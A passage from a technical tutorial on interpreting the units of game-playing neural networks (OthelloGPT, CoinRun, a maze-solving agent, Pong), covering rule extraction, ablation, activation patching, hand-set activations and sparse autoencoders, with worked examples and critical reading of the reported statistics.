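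The other 1,135 neurons may still follow rules. A rule for trapping one disc needs three conditions, but a rule for trapping three discs needs five, which is too many for a tree of depth 4. Some neurons may instead respond to continuous quantities or be interpretable only in groups.

### Testing the rules against control patterns

A tree can predict a neuron's activation well from facts that merely accompany its real trigger, and the neuron might not matter to the network either way. Singh and colleagues replaced the well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead fixed the same neurons at their average activations, accuracy fell sharply. The trees had therefore captured most of the information the network used from these neurons.

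They then tested specific rules. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, they picked two three-square patterns that make the move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then set the neurons whose rules matched the target pattern to zero, a method called ablation. If the rules are right, the network should become less likely to predict the move when only the target pattern makes it legal, and be much less affected when only the control pattern does.

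The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, from positions in 500 test games.

| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share of cases below 5% | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share of cases below 1% | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

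On the strictest measure, the effect is ten times as large for the target pattern. This supports the rules, since ablating arbitrary neurons should have affected both patterns about equally. But the factor of ten is the most favourable number. The average fall in probability is only twice as large, and the researchers left out the 12 playable squares near the centre after seeing poor results there. With all 60 squares included, the strictest measure is 0.058 for the target pattern and 0.015 for the other, a factor of about four. The move also kept more than 1% of its original probability in over 90% of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise that it is legal.

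A further check showed that what triggers a neuron does not reliably indicate its function. The researchers ranked neurons by how exclusively they fired when the last move had flipped the disc on square G2, then examined the top four. Two of them updated the network's record of the board to mark G2 as the opponent's. The other two had different functions related to G2.

### Rules for reinforcement learning agents

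*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) applied a similar idea to agents that did learn by reinforcement. One agent plays Blackjack, and the other plays LunarLander, in which it fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The LunarLander agent receives eight numbers, such as height and speed, rather than images. The researchers divided each continuous number into four ranges at the points where the agent's value estimate changes most. They then searched for the formula over these ranges that best matched a neuron's firing, as measured by Jaccard similarity.

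For neuron 19, the best formula was "left leg on the ground AND right leg on the ground", with a similarity of 0.984. Neuron 41 scored higher, at 0.999, but its formula is a jumble of rotation, sideways speed, height and leg contact. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a detector of "high-energy" states, but the score could also be high because the neuron and the formula are both active in nearly every state. If a neuron fires in 95% of states, a formula that is always true has a similarity of 0.95, and a long chain of ORs can come close to always being true. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons that fired in fewer than 5% of states, but neurons that fire nearly all the time need the same caution. Reporting how often both the neuron and the formula are active would show whether this explains the score.

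### False alarms

The cases in which a unit fires without its supposed trigger are often more informative than the score. With labels, we can simply list them. The CoinRun researchers found the false coin and the false buzzsaw without labels, by searching for surprising steps. They measured surprise with *generalised advantage estimation*, which compares what happened with the value estimate $V$:

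$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda = 0.95$ makes later surprises count for less.

The false coin raised the value estimate by 3 percentage points for one step. If we ignore the small effect of discounting, $\delta$ was +0.03 when the estimate rose and −0.03 when it fell. At the step before the mistake, the two nearly cancelled, so $\hat A$ was close to zero. At the mistaken step, only the fall remained, so $\hat A$ was about −0.03 and the search picked out the image with the false coin. The crouching character mistaken for a buzzsaw lowered the estimate by 9 points, so $\hat A$ at that step was about +0.09.

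A surprising step does not show which unit was responsible, so the researchers used attribution to find out. In the second case, a real buzzsaw was also on the screen and could have caused the drop, but most of the negative attribution to the buzzsaw direction was at the character's position.

This search finds only mistakes that change the value estimate, and it doesn't show how common they are. We can't tell from two examples whether the coin unit's precision is 99% or 60%, but we can use them to design experiments. For example, we could move the shape that was mistaken for a coin, recolour it or remove the wall beside it, and record which changes stop the unit from activating.

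### Editing levels: buzzsaw or platform?

We can use edited levels to decide between explanations of the CoinRun direction labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". We choose a screen position and make four versions of the same scene, with a platform, a buzzsaw, both or neither at that position. Everything else stays the same, including the character and the velocity squares. We then record the activation of the neuron at that position.

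The next table shows what four kinds of unit would do, with invented activations.

| At the tested position | Platform unit | Buzzsaw unit | Either-or unit | Both-together unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four rows need testing because the dataset examples for this direction show only the last one, where a platform and a buzzsaw appear together and all four candidate units would respond identically. The direction is also active on platforms without buzzsaws, which is evidence against a buzzsaw unit and a unit that requires both. Testing a buzzsaw without a platform would distinguish between the remaining two candidates, a platform unit and a unit that responds to either object.

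Real activations will be messier. Suppose that the averages over many levels are 0.1 for neither, 1.8 for the platform, 0.3 for the buzzsaw and 2.1 for both (again invented). Adding a platform raises the activation by 1.7 without a buzzsaw and by 1.8 with one, or 1.75 on average. Adding a buzzsaw raises it by 0.2 or 0.3. To see whether the two objects depend on each other, we compute the *interaction*:

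$$I = a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{platform}} - a_{\text{buzzsaw}} + a_{\text{neither}} = 2.1 - 1.8 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1.$$

An interaction near zero means the two effects add up. The interaction is strongly negative for an either-or unit and strongly positive for a both-together unit. This unit therefore detects platforms and responds slightly to buzzsaws, like the toy unit that produced misleading dataset examples.

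The network replaces negative totals with zero, which can distort the result. For example, a unit might add 1 for a platform and 1 for a buzzsaw, then subtract 1.5. It would fire only when both are present, even though it just adds up its inputs. We can check for this by recording the total before this replacement.

If either a buzzsaw or a platform alone triggers the unit, the unit might be responding to two unrelated things or to one small pattern of pixels that both objects share. Covering parts of each object would help to tell which.

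Jiang and colleagues made a simpler edit to game states, changing one number so that a neuron's formula became false. LunarLander neuron 5 supposedly detects that the craft is to the right of the pad. When they changed the craft's horizontal position from 0.27 to −0.24, the neuron's total fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent fired the main engine instead of the left one. When they changed a Blackjack hand from 20 to 14, the total of a neuron for hands of 17 or more fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent asked for another card instead of stopping.

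These are single examples, and the edits are large. The Blackjack result would look the same if the neuron's real limit were 15 or 19, so comparing 16 with 17 would be a better test. The changed actions are also presented as evidence that the neurons drive the agent's decisions, but editing the input tests only what triggers a neuron. Changing the hand affects every neuron that depends on it, and the agent might have asked for a card even without this neuron.

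### How many levels to test

The sample size is effectively the number of separate levels, since two frames a few steps apart are nearly the same image. The 4.5 million situations in the Capture the Flag study, for example, amount to about 1,000 games from one player's point of view. The researchers kept all situations from a game together when they divided their data, so no probe was scored on a game it had trained on.

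In the buzzsaw experiment, we calculate the buzzsaw's effect within each level and then average over levels. If these effects have a standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ levels, the average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 0.8$ and 64 levels, the standard error is 0.1, so an estimated effect of 0.25 would have a margin of about two standard errors, or 0.2, either way. The true effect could be as small as 0.05 or as large as 0.45. We would need four times as many levels to halve the margin.

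Ruling out rare false alarms takes even more data. If a unit gives no false alarms in $n$ independent levels, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). After 300 levels without a false alarm, for example, the rate could still be about one level in 100.

The levels should also be new, because a hypothesis will seem to fit the observations that suggested it, even if it is wrong. In a procedurally generated game, a new range of seeds is enough. New levels are especially important after an automatic search, which may have tried thousands of formulas and kept the best.

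### Edits that look unnatural

A buzzsaw without a platform may have to float in mid-air, which the network has probably never seen. If the unit does not fire, it may not detect buzzsaws, or it may detect only those standing on something. If it fires, the cause could be the odd gap under the buzzsaw.

We can reduce the problem by making the change in the game program and letting it redraw the scene, so that the colours and edges match those of ordinary play. Another option is to stand the buzzsaw on a box, as long as we also test the box alone. Deleting a platform uncovers the background, and the false coin shows that backgrounds can set off a detector. We should therefore test each scene with several backgrounds. It also helps to make an edit of similar size that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. If the unit responds to that edit too, it may be reacting to unfamiliar images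 in general.

### A similar procedure for image classifiers

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) turns these steps into an automatic procedure for image classifiers. It selects neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median activation. This threshold would need adjusting for the CoinRun layer, where a neuron's median may well be zero. The procedure then crops the 20 images that activate each neuron most strongly to the active region and groups similar crops together, so that a neuron with two triggers can get two descriptions. A model trained on images and text picks the best descriptions for each group from a fixed list.

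To verify a description, researchers use an image generator to make new pictures from it. The *activation rate* is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real images do. The images that activated one neuron most strongly had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so the test supported only the second description.

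The method's lead over earlier ones depends partly on how it calculates the average activation rate. A verification step discards descriptions with below-average rates, and the method averages only the rest. On one classifier this gave 86%, compared with 73% without the verification step and 58% for the best earlier method. Almost half of the improvement therefore comes from discarding descriptions that did badly on the same measure. Discarding them helps someone who wants reliable descriptions, but it makes the method look better at finding them than it is.

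The activation rate is also a form of recall and has the same limitation. It can show that curly coats activate a neuron, but not that other things don't. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based on generated images are generally biased towards narrow descriptions, because a prompt does not list everything else that should activate the neuron.

The activation rate also depends on the image generator. The average rate fell to 75% for a classifier trained on satellite photographs, which the generated pictures resembled poorly. A game researcher can avoid this problem by using the game program to draw the pictures. The program can also produce thousands of levels in which the description is false. A unit that fires in many of those levels does not match its description, even if its activation rate is high.

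## Testing what the unit does to the agent's play

A unit can detect buzzsaws perfectly and still have no effect on how the agent plays. To test for an effect, we keep the screen the same, change the unit's activation, and let the network finish its computation. We can remove the unit, give it activations from another game state, or set its activation by hand. If the agent then runs into buzzsaws it otherwise avoids, its policy depends on the unit.

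### Ablation to zero or to the mean

The simplest way to *ablate*, or remove, a unit is to set its activation to zero. This suits a CoinRun channel that responds to the coin, because later layers then receive the same values from it as when there is no coin.

Setting a unit's activation to zero makes less sense if the unit is always active. For example, the activation of one channel in the last convolutional layer of the maze agent ranges from about 20 to 55. Suppose a later neuron takes the activation $a$ of such a channel and outputs $\max(0, a - 15)$. During normal play, this neuron always outputs something between 5 and 40. If we set $a$ to 0, the neuron outputs 0, which never happens in normal play. The agent may then fail even if the variation between 20 and 55 had no effect on its moves.

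*Mean ablation* sets $a$ to its average instead, so the later neuron outputs an ordinary 20 in every state. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a paper on language models, notes that zero is an arbitrary choice. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies between inputs.

The average should be taken separately at each position in a convolutional channel, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does for positions in a text. A single average over the whole screen would put a weak coin signal everywhere, including the left half, where coins never appear. The paper also describes a third option, which is to tune the replacement value so that it changes the network's output as little as possible. Any remaining damage is then more likely to come from the lost information than from a badly chosen constant.

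Mean ablation isn't always safer than zero ablation. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies networks that score a language model's answers, mean ablation gave more variable results, so the researchers used zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests treating an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value. For a unit that rarely fires, such as a coin channel, the two doses are nearly the same. For a unit that is always active, they can differ greatly, so both are worth trying. If zeroing the unit hurts the agent but setting it to its mean does not, the agent probably needs the unit's usual level rather than the information it carries.

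### Projecting a direction out of the weights

If the unit is a direction that combines several channels, zeroing all of those channels would remove too much. We want to remove only the part of the activations that lies along the direction. With $v$ for the direction's list of channel weights, the matrix that does this is

$$P = I - \frac{v v^T}{|v|^2}.$$

For two channels and $v = (2, 1)$, we have $|v|^2 = 5$ and

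$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Activations of $(4, 2)$ lie entirely along $v$, and $P$ turns them into $(0, 0)$. But when only the second channel is active, $P$ turns $(0, 5)$ into $(-2, 4)$. The first channel now has a negative activation, which the layer never produces. This doesn't happen with a one-hot direction such as $v = (1, 0)$, where $P$ sets the first channel to zero. The directions in the 2020 CoinRun network were close to one-hot, so projecting one out was nearly the same as zeroing a channel.

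The CoinRun researchers built the projection into the network's weights. At each position of its filters, the next convolutional layer multiplies the channel activations $a$ by a matrix of weights $K$, which gives $K^T a$. Replacing $K$ with $PK$ gives

$$(PK)^T a = K^T P a,$$

because $P$ is symmetric. This is exactly what the layer would compute if we projected the activations first. (A pooling step comes between the two layers, but it treats each channel separately, so it matters little for directions that are close to one-hot.) The edited network then plays by itself, without anyone changing its activations during the game.

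### Blinding the CoinRun agent

The researchers made two edited copies of the network, one without the buzzsaw direction and one without the direction for enemies moving left. They ran each copy on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. For comparison, they also ran the original network on 10,000 levels with invisible buzzsaws, to see how the agent failed when it could not see buzzsaws at all.

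| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction raised buzzsaw failures from 37 to 1,276. Other failures hardly changed, and the drop from 12 to 8 for enemies moving right could easily be chance. The researchers had selected the direction for its effect on the value function, but the edit shows that the policy depends on it too.

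The two edits also serve as controls for each other. Removing the enemy direction barely changed the number of buzzsaw failures, which went from 37 to 36. That number should have risen if any damage to this layer made the agent clumsy and buzzsaws were just the hardest obstacle.

The enemy edit was less precise, however. Failures caused by enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97, far too large an increase to be chance. The researchers point out that enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to detect an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned. Alternatively, the edited direction may also help detect enemies moving right. Recording which way each enemy was moving when it came into view would help distinguish the two explanations.

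The agent was far from completely blind to buzzsaws. Invisible buzzsaws raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, and the edit raised it by 12.39, so the edit achieved

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 39\%$$

of the effect of complete blindness. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws. It has no connections that bypass layer 2b, so the remaining information must pass through other directions in the same layer. The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure, but could not get past about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. This suggests that some of the remaining information is in directions that the network also uses for other things.

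The 39% measures how much the agent's play suffered, not the share of buzzsaw information in the direction. For example, if half of the usual signal is enough to make the agent jump, removing a direction that carries half of the information could cause no failures.

A stricter test would compare two objects on the same screen. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) runs a similar test on a network that solves Sudoku. The researchers took 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit, and set the neurons for one cell to their mean values. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, but the score for the other cell's digit hardly changed. In CoinRun, we could zero the buzzsaw channel around only one of two visible buzzsaws and check whether the agent still avoids the other.

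### Resampling the cheese channels

Ablation shows whether the agent needs a unit, but reveals little about how the rest of the network uses the unit's activations. *Resampling*, also called activation patching, is more informative. We run the network on another game state, save the unit's activations, and insert them while the network processes the original state. Every inserted value has occurred in real play, and we can choose the other state to match or differ from the original in the feature we care about.

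The best example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. The researchers studying this agent looked at a layer about halfway through its network, which has 128 channels with 16 by 16 activations each. They moved the cheese and found by eye that the positive activations of 11 channels moved with it.

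Setting one of these channels, number 55, to zero made the agent slightly less likely to seek the cheese. This shows that the channel has some influence, but the effect was small, and it would be compatible with many ideas about what the channel represents. If the 11 channels represent only the position of the cheese, two more specific predictions follow:

- Activations from a different maze with the cheese in the *same* place should change nothing, even though the walls are different.
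- Activations from a maze with the cheese *elsewhere* should make the agent behave as if the cheese were there.

The researchers tested this at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, inserting activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the inserted activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

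The difference supports the hypothesis, but the 11% should have been close to zero if the channels represented nothing else. The researchers conclude that the channels also weakly influence the agent's behavior through other factors. The 40% is hard to judge by itself, because the agent sometimes ignores the cheese, and cheese in two different places may call for the same move. It is best compared with how often the action changes when we move the real cheese to the same places.

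A second measurement was the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes. It included a control with 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters only for the cheese channels. But these channels also changed the agent's behavior more than the random ones did when the cheese stayed in the same place. The researchers suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the policy. That would explain why other information in these channels visibly affects behavior, but not why channels that track only the cheese would contain it. The averages are small partly because they include many squares where the agent has only one sensible move.

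Resampling can mislead when the two states differ in too many ways. To learn what a channel represents about cheese, the best source of activations is the same maze with only the cheese moved. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues which found that resampling estimates include interaction effects, and that these grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. Resampling can also put the network in a contradictory state, where the 11 resampled channels indicate cheese in one place while any other channels that track it still indicate another.

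### Setting an activation by hand

If the later layers get the cheese's location from channel 55, editing that channel should redirect the agent without the need for a second maze. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, at the position in channel 55 that corresponded to a target square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the usual route to the top right corner. In other mazes the agent ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

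To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and tried to direct the agent to every open square in turn. For a target that is $t$ steps away, they calculated

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the correct action at step $i$. This is the typical probability of a correct step. In 13-by-13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

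Both numbers are probabilities per step, not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at each step, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time ($0.647^{10}$), compared with 2.6% at 0.695, though it may still reach the target by correcting its mistakes. We also need to compare these results with the unmodified agent, because it already tends to walk towards some of these squares. The edits raised the average path probability at every distance from the usual route, so they did have an effect.

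Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that the network has other circuits for tracking cheese. This is plausible, but the edits may also have fallen short because one large number in an otherwise unchanged channel is a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces. They tuned the size of the edit by hand, and used +1.0 instead of +5.5 when they edited all 11 channels. To separate the two explanations, we could insert the activations of all 11 channels from the same maze with cheese on the target square. If this also works less well than real cheese, other channels must carry some of the information.

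The researchers also edited all 128 channels at once. For each maze, they calculated a *cheese vector* by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from those with cheese, both with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at decision squares, averaged over 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. One of the researchers suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a given place, so a stronger signal makes no difference once the cheese is detected. Someone who had tried only adding the vector might have concluded that it was irrelevant, so it makes sense to test a unit in both directions.

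It also matters which game states we use. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports edits to a Sokoban agent in which the researchers changed channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked well for most groups of channels, but less well for those that represent the agent's own planned movement. Those channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers had included states where it was. (Others have set units by hand in an agent for Heist.)

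### Is channel 55 a motive or a belief?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". In the online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why the researchers did not call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs, not its goals.

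One reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target that tracks the cheese. Channel 55 is in this part, so changing it changes the motivation. On this view, any motivation consists of simple steps that don't look like motivation by themselves. Another reply was that the cheese channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the agent only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel seems to start a slightly different computation that leads the agent to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

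The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans, since the same belief could lead it to do many different things. The researchers agreed that this method would probably not be practical for much more capable systems, and said they were mainly interested in how motivation works.

I think "belief about location" describes the evidence for channel 55 more precisely than "wanting the cheese", since its activations follow the cheese and editing them changes where the agent goes. But redirecting the agent can't decide between these descriptions, because the agent would go to the edited position under either one. To separate them, we would need an agent that uses an object's location for more than one purpose, such as approaching it in some levels and avoiding it in others. A unit for location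 would be active in both kinds of level, while a unit for wanting the object would be active only in levels where the agent approaches it.

### Channels that mean "go up"

The agent can't tell which way to move from the position of the cheese alone, because that also depends on the walls. A later investigation of the same network found channels closer to the output that indicate a direction of movement. It began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. Its activations, summed over all positions, were high when the path to the cheese led up, and those of channel 73 were high when the path led right.

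In mazes with the cheese in the usual top right region, a high total in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese was up. With the cheese elsewhere, a high total often meant that the top right corner was up instead, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was above 30. "Go up" is therefore a better label for the channel than "the cheese is up", although the two are practically equivalent on the training mazes.

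The investigator then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it should seldom need to go up. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, compared with 40% before. Removing a unit can therefore improve an agent's performance even when the unit's label is accurate, if the behavior it promotes is wrong for the levels tested.

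This fits the "go up" hypothesis, but any other change that made the agent less attracted to the top right corner could produce the same improvement. A good control would be to put the cheese in the top left corner, where zeroing channel 121 should make the agent do worse. Zeroing other channels of similar strength would also help.

### The three-neuron Pong agent

A neuron's function can be unclear even in a network with few active neurons. The Pong agent that Norton studied had only three active neurons in its first dense layer, numbered 42, 47 and 54. He used the *Fisher ratio* to measure how well each one separates the agent's actions. This ratio compares how much a neuron's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. Neurons 42 and 47 have ratios of 0.724 and 0.801, while neuron 54 has a ratio of only 0.014. Yet neuron 54 is the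 one whose removal cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4, on a scale from −21 to +21.

Norton explains the 12-point loss by saying that neuron 54 encodes value. Whether or not it does, removing it must have caused the loss by changing the policy, because the value function doesn't choose moves and Norton removed the neuron after training had ended.

Norton also reports that the three neurons together predict the value estimate almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.993. This is expected, because practically everything the value function receives about the game has to pass through them, and it doesn't show that any one of them specialises in value.

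A neuron can matter to the policy and still have a Fisher ratio of zero. Suppose that an agent moves up if neuron A's activation minus neuron B's is more than 2, and otherwise moves down:

| Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B | Action | Action with B set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Down | Down |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Up | Up |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Down | **Up** |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Up | Up |

Removing neuron B changes one action in four, because how the agent should respond to neuron A depends on neuron B. Comparing neuron B's averages for the two actions would miss this, since both are 1. In Pong, a neuron for the ball's direction might work like this, since the right move for a given ball position can depend on where the ball is going.

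Another possibility is that zero was a bad replacement value. If neuron 54 is always strongly active, the later layers may depend on its usual level. Setting it to its mean would test this. If the agent then scored about +19 again, the neuron's variation would hardly matter, and we would need neither the value explanation nor the one in the table. If the score stayed near +7, we could look for the states in which the agent's move changes and check what they have in common.

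Norton's other results show that we need ablation because counting active neurons isn't enough to tell whether an agent uses them. One Freeway agent had four active neurons in the same layer, but removing all four changed its score only from 22.0 to 21.9. In Freeway, an agent can get about 65% of the best score by always moving up, without using the screen. Another agent had five active neurons, and removing them cut its score from 20.8 to 0.

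Removing every active neuron at once does not show what any one of them does. It reduced the score to −21 in all of Norton's Pong agents that could play, including agents in which all 64 neurons were active. In those agents, the test switches off the whole layer, and an agent cannot play Pong without that layer, whatever its neurons represent.

### Redundancy and compensation

A unit can matter even if ablating it changes nothing. Suppose an agent jumps if either of two buzzsaw detectors is active. Removing one has no effect because the other still works, so we might wrongly dismiss both if we test them separately. We can check for this by removing them together. CoinRun's layer 2b has 32 channels and therefore only 496 pairs, so testing every pair would be feasible. We can also activate one detector in a scene without a buzzsaw. If the agent jumps, the detector can affect its play even though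 the agent doesn't need it.

In that example, the second detector does the same thing before and after the ablation. But a unit may also become more influential when another one is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this kind of compensation in language models, where removing one attention layer caused a later one to have a larger effect. This happens without any learning, because the later layer is responding to a changed input. The measured effect of an ablation can therefore understate what a unit does in the intact network.

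To detect compensation, we can record the later units before and after the ablation. We can then repeat the ablation while holding those units at their original activations, which shows what the missing unit contributed without their compensation. It is best to record whole layers, because *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons could account for most of the compensation in a layer, but that many others also changed slightly, in ways that partly cancelled out. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* raises the concern that some apparent compensation may depend on how large the intervention is, so it is also worth trying several replacement values.

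Game agents can also compensate for an intervention as they keep playing. A mouse that takes a wrong turn can go back, so its final score may not change. In CoinRun, however, one wrong move can end the level. We should therefore compare action probabilities on a fixed set of states to measure the immediate effect on the policy, and also let the agent play whole levels to see whether that effect matters to the outcome.

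### Activations that never occur in play

Any of these interventions can put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. The agent may then fail for reasons unrelated to the unit's function. Worse, it may behave exactly as we predicted, but for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* discusses work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an edit can succeed by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Other researchers dispute how often this happens in practice.

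Staying close to real activations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions produced unusual combinations of activations, even when the network's behavior was accurate. These interventions included simple ones that move the activations along a single average difference, much like the cheese vector.

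One control is to make a random change of the same size. When the maze researchers added random numbers of about the same magnitude as those in the cheese vector, the agent's behavior became somewhat incoherent. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent ignore the cheese but still navigate competently, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the layer. When we set an activation by hand, we should also try a range of values, starting with those the unit reaches in play. An effect that appears only at values far above those reached in play is weak evidence of what the unit normally does.

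For the +5.5 edit, we can also compare the activations in later layers with those from the same maze with real cheese on the target square. Some difference is normal, so we need a baseline, such as how much these activations vary when the cheese moves by one square. If the difference is much larger than that, the mouse may be going to the right place through a computation that the network never uses to find cheese.

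## Separating mixed responses with sparse autoencoders

If a channel responds to two unrelated things, ablating it removes both responses, and we can't tell which one affected the agent's behavior. We can use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network, to try to separate them. It learns to write a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or *latent*, has its own activation, so we can look for its trigger and test its effects as we would for a channel.

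### How an SAE works

Take the activations $h$ at one position of a convolutional layer, which is a list of 32 numbers in layer 2b of the 2020 CoinRun network. The *encoder* turns this list into an activation $f_i$ for each latent. The *decoder* then adds up the latents' contributions to get a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$f_i = \max\big(0,\; w_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

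The weights $w_i$ determine what activates latent $i$. The direction $d_i$ is the pattern over the 32 channels that the latent adds to the reconstruction, and $b$ and $c_i$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these, while the game network's own weights stay fixed, to minimise

$$|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

on activations from play. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises latent activity, so that most latents are zero at any one position, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active.

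Doubling every $d_i$ and halving every $f_i$ halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers either fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1 or multiply each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its $d_i$.

The penalty also makes active latents too weak. If a single latent should have strength $s$, training minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = s - \lambda/2$. Two common types of SAE avoid this. A *Top-K* SAE keeps the $K$ largest latents unchanged and sets the rest to zero. DuPlessie (2025) explains this method in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, a talk about game agents. A *JumpReLU* SAE gives each latent its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) preferred JumpReLU because Top-K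 activates $K$ latents even in simple positions that need fewer, which adds noise.

In a convolutional layer, each position is a separate example, so one CoinRun observation gives 1,024 lists of 32 numbers, one per channel. With four times as many latents as channels, the SAE turns each list into 128 latent activations, using the same weights at every position. Each latent has a 32 by 32 grid of activations, as each channel does. Like NMF, the SAE isn't given each list's screen position, so it can separate the coin direction's response to coins from its response to the velocity square only if other channels also respond differently to the two.

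### Two objects in one neuron

Earlier we saw how two neurons can represent three objects, with neuron 1 responding to both coins and enemies. An SAE with three latents can separate them, which NMF could not:

| Object present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Coin latent | Buzzsaw latent | Enemy latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

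The encoder can use the formulas that the next layer used to recover the objects, except that it multiplies the enemy formula by 1.41. The decoder reproduces the two neurons' activations using the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, each of length 1.

The SAE could also rebuild an enemy as a coin plus a buzzsaw. That would cost $1 + 1 = 2$ units of penalty, while a separate enemy latent costs only 1.41, so training favours the separate latent. (This ignores the slight weakening of the latents.)

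An SAE also does best with one latent for any two things that always appear together. If every coin had a wall in the same patch, for example, we would still need edited levels to find out which of the two the network detects.

### Checking the dictionary

One basic check is the share of the layer's variance that the reconstruction explains. This is the same $R^2$ used for the OthelloGPT trees, calculated over all the channels together. An SAE can score high on this check and still lose a rare feature. If coins account for 0.5% of the variance, an SAE that fails to reconstruct them can still explain 99.5%.

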